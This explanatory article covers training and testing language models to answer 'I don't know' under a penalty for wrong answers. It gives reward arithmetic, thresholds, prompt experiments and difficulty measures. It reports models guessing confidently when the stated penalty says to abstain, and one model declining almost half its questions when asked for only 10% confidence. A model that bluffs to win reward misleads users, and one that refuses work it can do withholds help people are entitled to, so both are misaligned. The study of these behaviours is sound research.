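# Training reasoning models to abstain under a penalty for wrong answers, and measuring whether abstention follows difficulty

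## What abstention is and how reward training shapes it

In research on language models, abstention is an explicit "I don't know" in place of an answer. A system that can abstain makes fewer mistakes but leaves some questions unanswered, which is worthwhile when a wrong answer is worse than none. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of labelling it. His rule, which still underlies the field, is to answer only when the chance of being right is high enough for the stakes.

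Reasoning models are language models that write out long reasoning before they give a final answer. Their developers train them largely on mathematics, logic and programming, because a program can check answers in those subjects. This training usually rewards only correct answers, so a model gains nothing by abstaining. If the training also penalizes wrong answers, abstaining can become the better choice.

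Some definitions of abstention are broader than others. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum that includes hedged and self-contradictory replies. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts caveats and partial answers. Training against an automatic checker calls for a narrower definition, so here abstention means giving a fixed phrase that a program can recognise, "I don't know". The checker grades a hedged reply such as "probably 42" as an answer.

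### Three kinds of non-answer

A model may have reason to abstain because of the question, its own limits, or the harm an answer could do. Wen and colleagues organize their survey around these three cases, which need different training and tests.

The main case here is a problem that has an answer the model may fail to find. Whether the model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer and on how often the model solves the problem. A model that solves a competition problem in nine attempts out of ten has much less reason to abstain than a weaker model that solves it in three, so such a problem can't have a fixed "should abstain" label.

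For a question with no answer, the label depends mostly on the question rather than the model. In one example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner with a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Even a very capable model can't work out the dose without it. Their benchmark holds more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, in six groups: questions whose answer nobody knows, false premises, questions whose answers have changed since the model was trained, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. The third group is an exception, because its labels depend on when a model's training data end. The researchers made the mathematics and science questions themselves, by taking ordinary test problems and deleting everything before the final question.

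When a model refuses on safety grounds, it may be able to answer. It declines because the answer would help someone do harm, and its chance of being correct doesn't affect the decision.

Some recent work asks whether these behaviours use the same mechanisms inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares matched prompts and finds a shared general commitment to declining, with features specific to each type emerging sharply in the final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) adds ambiguous questions to the comparison and also finds internal directions that overlap only partly. Evidence from training suggests more separation. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, the parameter update for abstention was almost perpendicular to the update for safety refusal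 (a cosine of −0.03). After abstention training, the model refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and refused no harmless ones. These findings are compatible, since the first two papers examine a model's internal state while it declines and the third examines which weights change during training. The third result matters most for anyone training a model, because it shows that teaching abstention need not disturb safety refusals, at least in this one model.

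### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the standard way to train a reasoning model on problems with known answers. The model receives a problem and samples one or more solutions, each with its working and a final answer. A checker compares each final answer with the reference answer and sets the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions with higher rewards more probable.

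The checker can be very simple. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on competition mathematics with a rule that gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The rule ignores the working, so it gives 1 to a lucky guess and 0 to a careful attempt with a mistake in the last line.

A raw reward gives no indication of how good a solution was for that particular problem, so the algorithm needs a baseline. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, does without that network. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes the resulting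 score as the value of a completion relative to its peers from the same prompt. For solution $i$ with reward $R_i$, the score, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G),$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the solution gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the solution more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

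The standard form of GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this standard deviation as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of the group's $G$ solutions are correct. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 when four solutions are correct and about 0.33 when only one is. Dividing by the smaller number makes the advantages larger, so problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves get extra weight. Liu and colleagues regard this as a bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops both this division and a separate division by response length.

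The difference matters more once wrong answers carry a penalty. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), dividing by the standard deviation also moves the point at which training starts to favour abstention. Bottman and Oblomkov train without the division, as do Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) in the logic puzzle experiments in *Honesty over Accuracy*.

### Why a 0/1 reward favours guessing

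Suppose a model would answer a problem correctly with probability $p$. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more than abstaining on average whenever $p > 0$, and the same when $p = 0$. For example, a random guess among four options earns 0.25 on average.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about benchmarks, the public tests developers use to compare and choose models. They consider a test-taker who is uncertain about the right answer and a grader that gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for an error or an abstention. Some response must be correct, so at least one has a positive probability of scoring, while an abstention always scores zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes.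 The proof is trivial, but the result is useful because many tests meet its conditions. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The ten include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale, and its rubric may place an honest "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains factual errors.

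Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how a penalty for wrong answers can change rankings. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, it would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8. A model that always abstained would score zero, higher than either.

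This establishes an incentive, but it is harder to show how much benchmark scores have actually made models bluff, because the scores affect models through many decisions by developers about data, methods and which model to release. The link is much more direct in RLVR, where training optimizes the 0/1 score itself.

Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, and saw that its RLVR stage reduced abstention on their unanswerable questions. They also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. This second result is weaker evidence about RLVR, because both reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning traces and did not go through RLVR themselves. All of these questions lack an answer, so the results bear only indirectly on problems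 that a model might solve.

### One group of eight answers

As a remedy, Mohamadi, Wang and Li propose a small change to the reward. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ, where the trainer chooses λ, the error penalty. Setting λ to 0 restores the ordinary reward.

To see the effect on training, suppose a model samples a group of eight responses to one problem, of which three are correct, three are wrong and two are "I don't know". Here are the advantages under three rewards, without division by the standard deviation.

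| Reward | Group mean | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise (λ = 0) | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| λ = 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| λ = 2 | −0.375 | +1.375 | −1.625 | +0.375 |

In the top row, the three correct answers bring the mean reward to 3/8. Wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, which is 3/8 below the mean. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" exactly as strongly as an error, even though the model was wrong in half of its attempts to answer.

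With λ = 1, the three gains and three losses cancel, so the mean reward is 0, the same as the reward for abstaining. The update still favours correct answers over wrong ones, so the model can keep learning to solve the problem, but it neither reinforces nor discourages the sampled abstentions.

With λ = 2 the rewards add up to 3 − 6 = −3, which makes the mean −0.375. An abstention now beats the average by 0.375, and training makes it more probable. A correct answer still has by far the largest advantage. (Standard GRPO would rescale each row and leave every sign as it is; the distortion comes from the different weights it gives to different groups.)

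The same arithmetic works for any mixture. If $c$ answers in a group are correct and $w$ are wrong, an abstention in that group has an advantage of

$$\frac{\lambda w - c}{G}.$$

This is positive when the share of attempted answers that are correct, $c/(c+w)$, is below λ/(1+λ), the threshold at which answering and abstaining have the same expected reward. At λ = 0 the expression reduces to $-c/G$, which is never positive, so the ordinary reward cannot reinforce a sampled abstention on any problem. If every attempt at a problem fails, all eight responses receive a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

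A penalty changes what happens on that hopeless problem. With λ = 1, six wrong answers and two abstentions have a mean reward of −0.75, so each abstention scores +0.75 relative to that mean and each wrong answer −0.25. On an easy problem with six correct answers and two abstentions, the mean is +0.75 and each abstention scores −0.75. The same fixed reward therefore encourages abstention where the model fails and discourages it where the model succeeds, without difficulty labels.

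The first of two complications is that GRPO compares only the responses it has sampled. If all eight attempt an answer, there is no abstention to reinforce, even if every answer is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a general result for a choice between two kinds of response: the expected push on a problem is proportional to $h(1-h)$ times the difference between the two kinds' average rewards, where $h$ is the probability that the model gives one of them. For a given difference, the push is strongest when the model is evenly split and approaches zero as the model comes to give the same kind every time.

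The other complication is that all problems share one set of parameters, so an update that makes "I don't know" more probable on one problem generally changes its probability on others too, by an amount that depends on how similarly the network represents the problems. A model trained on a batch of hard problems might learn to abstain when its working is going badly, but it might instead learn to abstain on long questions, on geometry, or more often in general. Each of these would raise the reward on that batch. The arithmetic for a single group doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so it doesn't establish whether training under a penalty makes a model abstain on the problems it would probably get wrong and not on those it would have solved.

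## Setting the penalty, and why stating it in the prompt is not enough

The calculation for a group of sampled answers gave a threshold of λ/(1+λ). Comparing the average reward for answering one problem with the reward for abstaining on it gives the same threshold more simply.

Suppose a model has a candidate answer that is correct with probability $p$. Giving that answer earns 1 with probability $p$ and loses λ with probability $1-p$, so the average reward is

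$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda.$$

Abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays more whenever

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The table gives the threshold for each of the six penalties that Mohamadi and colleagues used on logic puzzles, and the average reward for answering at two values of $p$.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Average reward for answering, p = 0.80 | Average reward for answering, p = 0.95 |
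|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −1.20 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −3.20 | −0.05 |

A model that solves a problem in 80% of its attempts should answer it at λ = 2 and abstain at λ = 5. At λ = 20, even a model that solves it 95% of the time should abstain, because the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952.

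The threshold rises quickly at first and then levels off. Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves it by 50 percentage points, while raising λ from 10 to 20 moves it by about four. But the reward lost by misjudging $p$ keeps growing. The average reward for answering is $(1+\lambda)(p-t)$, where $t$ is the threshold, so answering a problem five points below the threshold loses 0.1 on average at λ = 1 and 1.05 at λ = 20. At high penalties, the decision to answer therefore depends on small differences in success rate among problems the model nearly always solves, and those differences are hard to measure. A model with a true success rate of 90% on a problem will get eight out of eight attempts right 43% of the time.

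For a threshold t, the penalty is λ = t/(1−t). A 95% threshold needs a penalty of 19, and a 99% threshold needs a penalty of 99.

### Where the rule comes from

Chow's 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, contains the same rule in terms of costs. Let $C_c$, $C_r$ and $C_e$ be the costs of a correct label, a rejection and an error. The best system accepts its most probable label when the probability of that label exceeds

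$$1 - \frac{C_r - C_c}{C_e - C_c}.$$

Costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so here they are −1, 0 and λ. The expression becomes 1 − 1/(1+λ), which equals λ/(1+λ).

Computer scientists later studied programs that learn a concept from examples and may say "I don't know". In 1988 Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan asked for learners that are "reliable", meaning they never give a wrong prediction, and "useful", meaning they seldom decline to give one. Banning errors corresponds to an unlimited penalty. In 2010 Amin Sayedi, Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Avrim Blum relaxed the ban by allowing the learner a fixed number of mistakes, and worked out how many "don't know" replies it then needs. Their learner has a limit on total errors, whereas a model trained with λ is penalized for each one. Some users want a limit, such as no more than 3% wrong, and have to find the value of λ that produces that error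 rate.

### Reward tables with the same threshold

Papers on abstention use several reward tables that look different and lead to the same decision. For any rewards $R_c$ for a correct answer, $R_a$ for abstaining and $R_w$ for a wrong answer, the threshold and the equivalent penalty are

$$t = \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_c - R_w}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_c - R_a}.$$

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target $t$ to every test question, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Their examples mistakenly pair a target of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which gives a threshold of 0.67. The formula gives a penalty of 3, and the 2026 article has the right figure. There, Kalai and colleagues score a wrong answer as 0 and an abstention as $t$, because they find this version easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when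 it is more than 75% likely to be right.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varies the reward for abstaining, $a$, between −0.95 and 0.3. Abstaining can still be the better choice when $a$ is negative, because a wrong answer scores lower. At $a = -0.25$, for example, answering has the higher expected reward only when the probability of being correct, $p$, exceeds 0.375. By Mohamadi and colleagues' calculation, this range of $a$ corresponds to penalties between 0.03 and 1.86. Bottman and Oblomkov give a fixed reward $b$ for "I don't know", $r$ for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so answering has the higher expected reward when $pr$ exceeds $b$.

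| Reward scheme | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Threshold | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −λ | λ/(1+λ) | λ |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 0 | −t/(1−t) | t | t/(1−t) |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | t | 0 | t | t/(1−t) |
| Jha and colleagues | 1 | a | −1 | (1+a)/2 | (1+a)/(1−a) |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | r | b | 0 | b/r | b/(r−b) |

School examinations fit the same pattern. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This penalty, λ = 0.25, gives a threshold of 0.2, which equals the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing therefore earned nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one option gained by guessing. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a test made of questions with the correct option removed, scores a correct answer +4 and a wrong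 one between −0.5 and −2, so its penalties are only 0.125 to 0.5 on the scale used here.

Two reward tables with the same threshold can still train a model differently. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in GRPO, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies the advantages by the same constant, unless the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. At a threshold of 0.95, the rewards in the 2026 scheme of Kalai and colleagues span 1 point, while those in the equivalent scheme with a penalty of 19 span 20. Optimizers such as Adam, which normalize step size, cancel most of that difference, but they don't correct the balance between this reward and any other. A trainer who switches tables should therefore rescale any bonus for correct formatting by the same factor.

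The threshold also doesn't determine how often a model will abstain. With $a$ = 0, which is λ = 1, Jha and colleagues trained two small models on medical exam questions. Qwen-3-4B, which answered 67.5% of the questions correctly before training, abstained on 16% afterward. Granite-3.3-2B, which answered 46.8% correctly before training, abstained on 78% afterward. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact figures are rough, but the direction fits the rule, since a weaker model has more problems below any given threshold.

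### Choosing λ from the cost of an error

The formula for the equivalent λ can also be used to choose λ. The numerator is how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, and the denominator is how much better a correct answer is than an abstention.

Suppose a firm uses a model to answer queries. A correct answer costs nothing more, an abstention sends the query to a specialist who charges $20, and a wrong answer does $120 of damage. Compared with abstaining, a correct answer saves $20 and a wrong one loses an extra $100, so λ is 5 and the threshold is 0.83. If the specialist's fee rises to $40, a correct answer saves $40 and a wrong one loses an extra $80, so λ falls to 2 and the threshold to 0.67, although an error does the same damage as before. Setting λ from the damage alone is an easy mistake, because it ignores the cost of abstaining.

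The penalty should also take into account the time needed to check an answer, which Mohamadi and colleagues note may be milliseconds for trivia and hours for a formal proof. As illustrations, they suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, but they don't derive either number from data.

A single λ penalizes all errors equally, though some do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry, and that overstating the lift's capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. They also observe that OpenAI's published guidance only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every λ above zero is consistent with that ranking, so a developer who wants to train on it still has to choose a number, and no single number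 is right for a model that serves many kinds of user.

Users who want to keep wrong answers below a set rate have to find the penalty λ by experiment. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model gave wrong answers 5.2% of the time at λ = 5 and 2.8% of the time at λ = 10. A limit of 3% would therefore require the higher penalty, which also raised abstention from 13% to 34%.

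The penalty that reflects how bad a wrong answer is isn't always the best one to train with. When the researchers scored their MATH models with a penalty of 5, the model trained at λ = 2 did slightly better (0.571 per problem) than the one trained at λ = 5 (0.561). A difference this small could be noise from training, but it suggests choosing the scoring penalty based on how bad a wrong answer is, training at a few values around it, and keeping the model that scores best on held-out problems. A penalty can also be too high for a model's accuracy. Among the medical models that answered a meaningful share of questions, none was right on more than 87% of its answers, below the 91% needed at λ = 10, and the model trained at that penalty abstained on nearly everything.

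### What the derivation assumes

The derivation takes $p$ as known, but a model has to estimate its chance of being correct from indirect signs, such as an unresolved contradiction in its working. If it estimates a 95% chance on problems that it solves 80% of the time, then at λ = 5 it will answer them and lose an average of 0.2 on each. Mohamadi and colleagues state that the threshold is the best rule for a decision-maker with accurate probabilities, and that training is not guaranteed to produce it.

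Here $p$ also means the probability that the checker will accept the answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is right. The same researchers audited the MATH results and found that between 10% and 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation, such as the command used to typeset a fraction. These were at most about 1% of all responses. But rejecting a correct answer lowers the model's score by 1 + λ points, so a checker that is tolerable at λ = 1 can do noticeable harm at λ = 20.

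The derivation treats the candidate answer as fixed, but in training it changes because the model is learning to solve problems while it learns when to abstain. For a given problem, $p$ might rise from 0.4 early in a run to 0.9 later if the model keeps attempting it. Abstaining is the better choice early on for any λ above 0.67, but it removes the attempts the model would have learned from.

Finally, the derivation ignores the tokens that reasoning uses. A reasoning model often has no candidate answer when it must choose whether to keep working, check its work, guess or give up. More work may raise $p$, but it may also use up the token limit, which was 4,096 in the logic-puzzle experiments. The chance of success then depends on the model, its token limit and how it checks its work, as well as on the problem. Suppose a model under λ = 2 stops at $p$ = 0.6 and abstains. It has followed the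 rule for the answer it had, but if another thousand tokens would have raised $p$ to 0.95, it stopped too soon.

### Telling the model the penalty

Because the rule is one line of arithmetic, a model might be able to work out when to abstain without training if the prompt states the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with 11 models, mostly of the 2025 generation, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's two main models. They used 1,319 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

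Every prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply. The control prompt did not mention points. The prompts in the other four conditions stated that a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100, depending on the condition. They also told the model to maximize its expected reward, which means answering only when its probability of being correct is above 0.50, 0.83, 0.96 or 0.99, respectively.

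No model abstained on MedQA under any condition, in about 70,000 responses, though between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model with 6% wrong answers scores about −5 per question, while always abstaining scores 0. The models also abstained on almost nothing in GSM8K. They were right on 85% to 96% of those problems, so answering nearly all of them is sensible at a penalty of 1 and defensible for most of the models at 5, but makes no sense at 100. Abstention stayed flat as the penalty rose a hundredfold, which is better evidence of failure than the low abstention rate itself.

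GPQA is much harder, with accuracies between 24% and 74%, and some models did abstain more under the penalty there. GPT-4o changed most, abstaining on 4.91% of questions in the control condition (22 questions) and 20.76% at a penalty of 100 (93 questions). DeepSeek-Chat went from 1.56% to 10.94%. Both increases were far too small. GPT-4o still answered almost four in five questions, although the rule called for 99% certainty and no model was right more than 74% of the time. The models trained for long reasoning did no better.

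In one GSM8K transcript, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a question about two salaries was ambiguous and that, given the five-point penalty, "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then answered $99,076.92, which was marked wrong. The researchers present this as a model recognizing uncertainty and failing to act on it. But the answer is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, a natural reading of the question, so this is a weak example of reckless guessing. It does show how demanding a penalty of 100 is, since errors in the answer key on just 1% of questions would give even a perfect solver a slightly negative score.

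The researchers conclude that a prompt can't override training that has rewarded any answer over none. They tested this on a model whose training history they knew, Qwen3-1.7B after a short round of training with the ordinary 0/1 reward, using medical questions from the MedMCQA collection. The model abstained on 6.6% of the questions when the prompt stated a penalty of 1, and on 5.9% when it stated a penalty of 5. Copies of the same model trained with those penalties in the actual reward abstained on 46% and 93%. This comparison is more convincing than the survey of 11 models because the starting model and the questions were the same and the prompt always stated the penalty.

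Later models respond more to a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's factual questions with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the models abstained more at the higher thresholds. But at 0.75 and 0.9 (penalties of 3 and 9), all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This improved every model's score at every penalty, so the models could evidently get better information about their own reliability than they used in a single reply.

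### Offering abstention and applying a threshold

A prompt that states a penalty usually makes "I don't know" an acceptable reply and also sets how sure the model should be before answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these two effects. The main experiment tested 12 versions of four openly documented models, with three to eight billion parameters, on short factual questions. Some prompts stated a threshold, mostly in the wording of Kalai and colleagues, and others stated no scoring rule. Moon ran both kinds with and without an added line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

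At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With no scoring rule in the prompt, it raised abstention from 4% to 54%. With the line and the scoring rule both in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, but abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise. Without the line it had plenty of room, and the higher threshold still lowered it by 5.5 points. Eight other open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, gave similar results. With the line, the higher threshold changed their abstention by between −0.6 and +4.8 points, although several of them had plenty of room to rise.

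One explanation is that the models can't estimate their chance of being right. Moon tested this with a prompt that showed a model its own earlier answer, gave the probability $p$ that the answer was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the 12 versions averaged 0.04, so poor estimates of $p$ can't be the whole explanation. Some of the models also gave weight to their own opinion of the answer, which makes the result harder to interpret. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded more to the supplied probability (0.46 and 0.31), but their abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about three points between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

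Models can also be too cautious. In a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues, which Moon cites, GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions when the instructions set the threshold at only 10%. The same model answered four-fifths of GPQA under a penalty of 100. The format of the questions and the wording of the instructions seem to matter more than the stated threshold or penalty.

A trained model and its untrained baseline need the same prompt for a fair comparison. If one line in a prompt can raise abstention by 71 points, a comparison where only the trained model gets that line mostly measures the line's effect. Moon's models were small and gave short replies with little room for reasoning, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models, which did adjust somewhat in the SimpleQA experiment. Training with many different penalties in the prompt is a separate method with its own difficulties.

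### How often released models guess

Leading models almost never abstain on some tests, but they abstain more often on others. The best current evidence for this comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to make it clear if they don't know, and that this is better than giving a wrong answer, but it states no penalty.

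The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero, which corresponds to λ = 1. At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Scores have risen a great deal since, and GPT-6 Astra led one 2026 ranking on the company's website, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, with 44.

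A separate figure, which the company calls the hallucination rate, measures guessing:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The guessing rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model did not answer correctly. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported rates of 81% for GPT-5 at its high effort setting, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The most cautious model they tested declined 58% of the questions. The 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43. The difference means that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, so its guessing rate was roughly 73%. Leading models therefore differ widely in how readily they decline to answer under the same mild instruction. These figures don't show why, and a difference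 in training rewards is only one possible explanation.

Comparisons with 2025 need some care. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis warns that most models' net scores fell for that reason alone. The guessing rate should have changed less, because it excludes questions that a model answers correctly.

In the prompt-only experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues varied the stated penalty and looked for a change in behaviour, mostly on reasoning problems. AA-Omniscience gives one instruction without numbers and measures how often a model guesses on factual questions. A model could have a low guessing rate and still ignore a stated penalty, by abstaining equally often at λ = 1 and λ = 100. The AA-Omniscience results therefore don't show whether Claude 4.5 Haiku would answer more often if the penalty for errors were low.

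A low guessing rate can also come from declining too much. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 20. Its guessing rate is 50% and its net score is 40. If it also declines 20 of the questions it had answered correctly, its guessing rate drops to 33%, but its net score falls to 20. In the same 2026 ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest guessing rate, 1%.

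A model can also have a high guessing rate when it answers only the questions it should. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and can't improve on that, it should answer them all under a penalty of 1. It will get about 30 wrong and decline none, which gives a guessing rate of 100% and a net score of about 40, the best it can achieve. Distinguishing this model from one that answers when it shouldn't requires an estimate of the model's chance of being right on each question, which counts of right, wrong and missing answers don't provide.

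## Measuring difficulty and defining calibrated abstention

Whether a model should answer a problem depends on its chance of solving it, so judging its abstentions requires a measure of difficulty. One approach is to label each problem in advance, based on its structure or on how well people or other models do on it. The other is to have a specific model attempt the problem many times and record its success rate, $p$.

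### Labels fixed in advance

The logic puzzles of Mohamadi and colleagues take place on an island where knights make only true statements and knaves make only false ones. The solver has to work out from these statements which inhabitants are knights and which are knaves. An easy puzzle has statements such as "Henry is a knave", while a hard one has conditions nested inside other conditions. The difficulty label, which the model never sees, depends on the number of nested conditionals and on whether "if and only if" appears. The number of inhabitants doesn't affect the label, although five inhabitants allow 32 combinations of knights and knaves and seven allow 128.

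Other labels come from people. MATH sorts competition problems into five levels, and experts rated the questions in GPQA after writing them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) warns that such ratings mostly reflect how hard people find a question. Human results can also serve as labels, but they sometimes rank tasks in the wrong order for models. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of simple tasks, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64 across 19 task types. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and the models had trouble counting objects, which people found easy. On the Dutch word puzzles of *The Shared Word* (2026), model accuracy generally rose with human accuracy, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed.

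Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, replaces human opinion with a table of who solved what. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each problem $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A common extension adds a discrimination parameter for each problem, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that this parameter can reduce the influence of mislabelled problems.

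Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to public results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six test sets. They then compared the fitted difficulties with the usual shortcuts for estimating difficulty. The number of reasoning steps correlated with the difficulty for models at 0.49 in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH. For answer length, the correlation was 0.56 in MATH and −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The fitted difficulties also carried over to models that were not used in the fitting. Qwen3 models became steadily less accurate from the easiest tenth of the problems to the hardest.

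Competition ratings predict difficulty for models somewhat better than step counts do, but not well enough to replace a model's own results. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on 500 MATH problems, the typical difficulty for models rose with the human level, but so did the spread within a level. In *RIDE* (2025), human ratings of competition problems correlated at only 0.34 with the models' error rate.

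Human-rated difficulty may nevertheless be easier for a model to learn. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear predictors on models' activations. The best one reached a correlation of 0.88 with human-based ratings of competition problems, but only 0.58 with ratings derived from models' attempts at grade-school problems. Because the problems also differed, the gap may not be due to the type of rating alone. Still, a model trained under a penalty for wrong answers could plausibly learn to abstain on problems that look hard to people before it learns which problems it fails.

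### Why the threshold needs a success rate

A difficulty label such as "hard" or "level 5" can't be compared with the threshold λ/(1+λ), which is a probability. The label also stays the same when the model or the penalty changes, even though the right choice between answering and abstaining can change.

Item response theory comes closer, because it predicts a probability for each pair of model and problem. In the Rasch model, $P_{ij}$ exceeds λ/(1+λ) exactly when

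$$\beta_i < \theta_j - \ln\lambda.$$

At λ = 1 the model should answer every problem whose difficulty is below its ability. At λ = 20 it should answer only those at least 3.0 units below. This rule assumes that the problems have the same order of difficulty for every model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that the version with discrimination still predicts that a more able model has a better chance on every problem, and adds a term for how well a particular model suits a particular problem. Such a term can capture a two-digit error rate on geometry in an otherwise strong model, which a single ability score can't.

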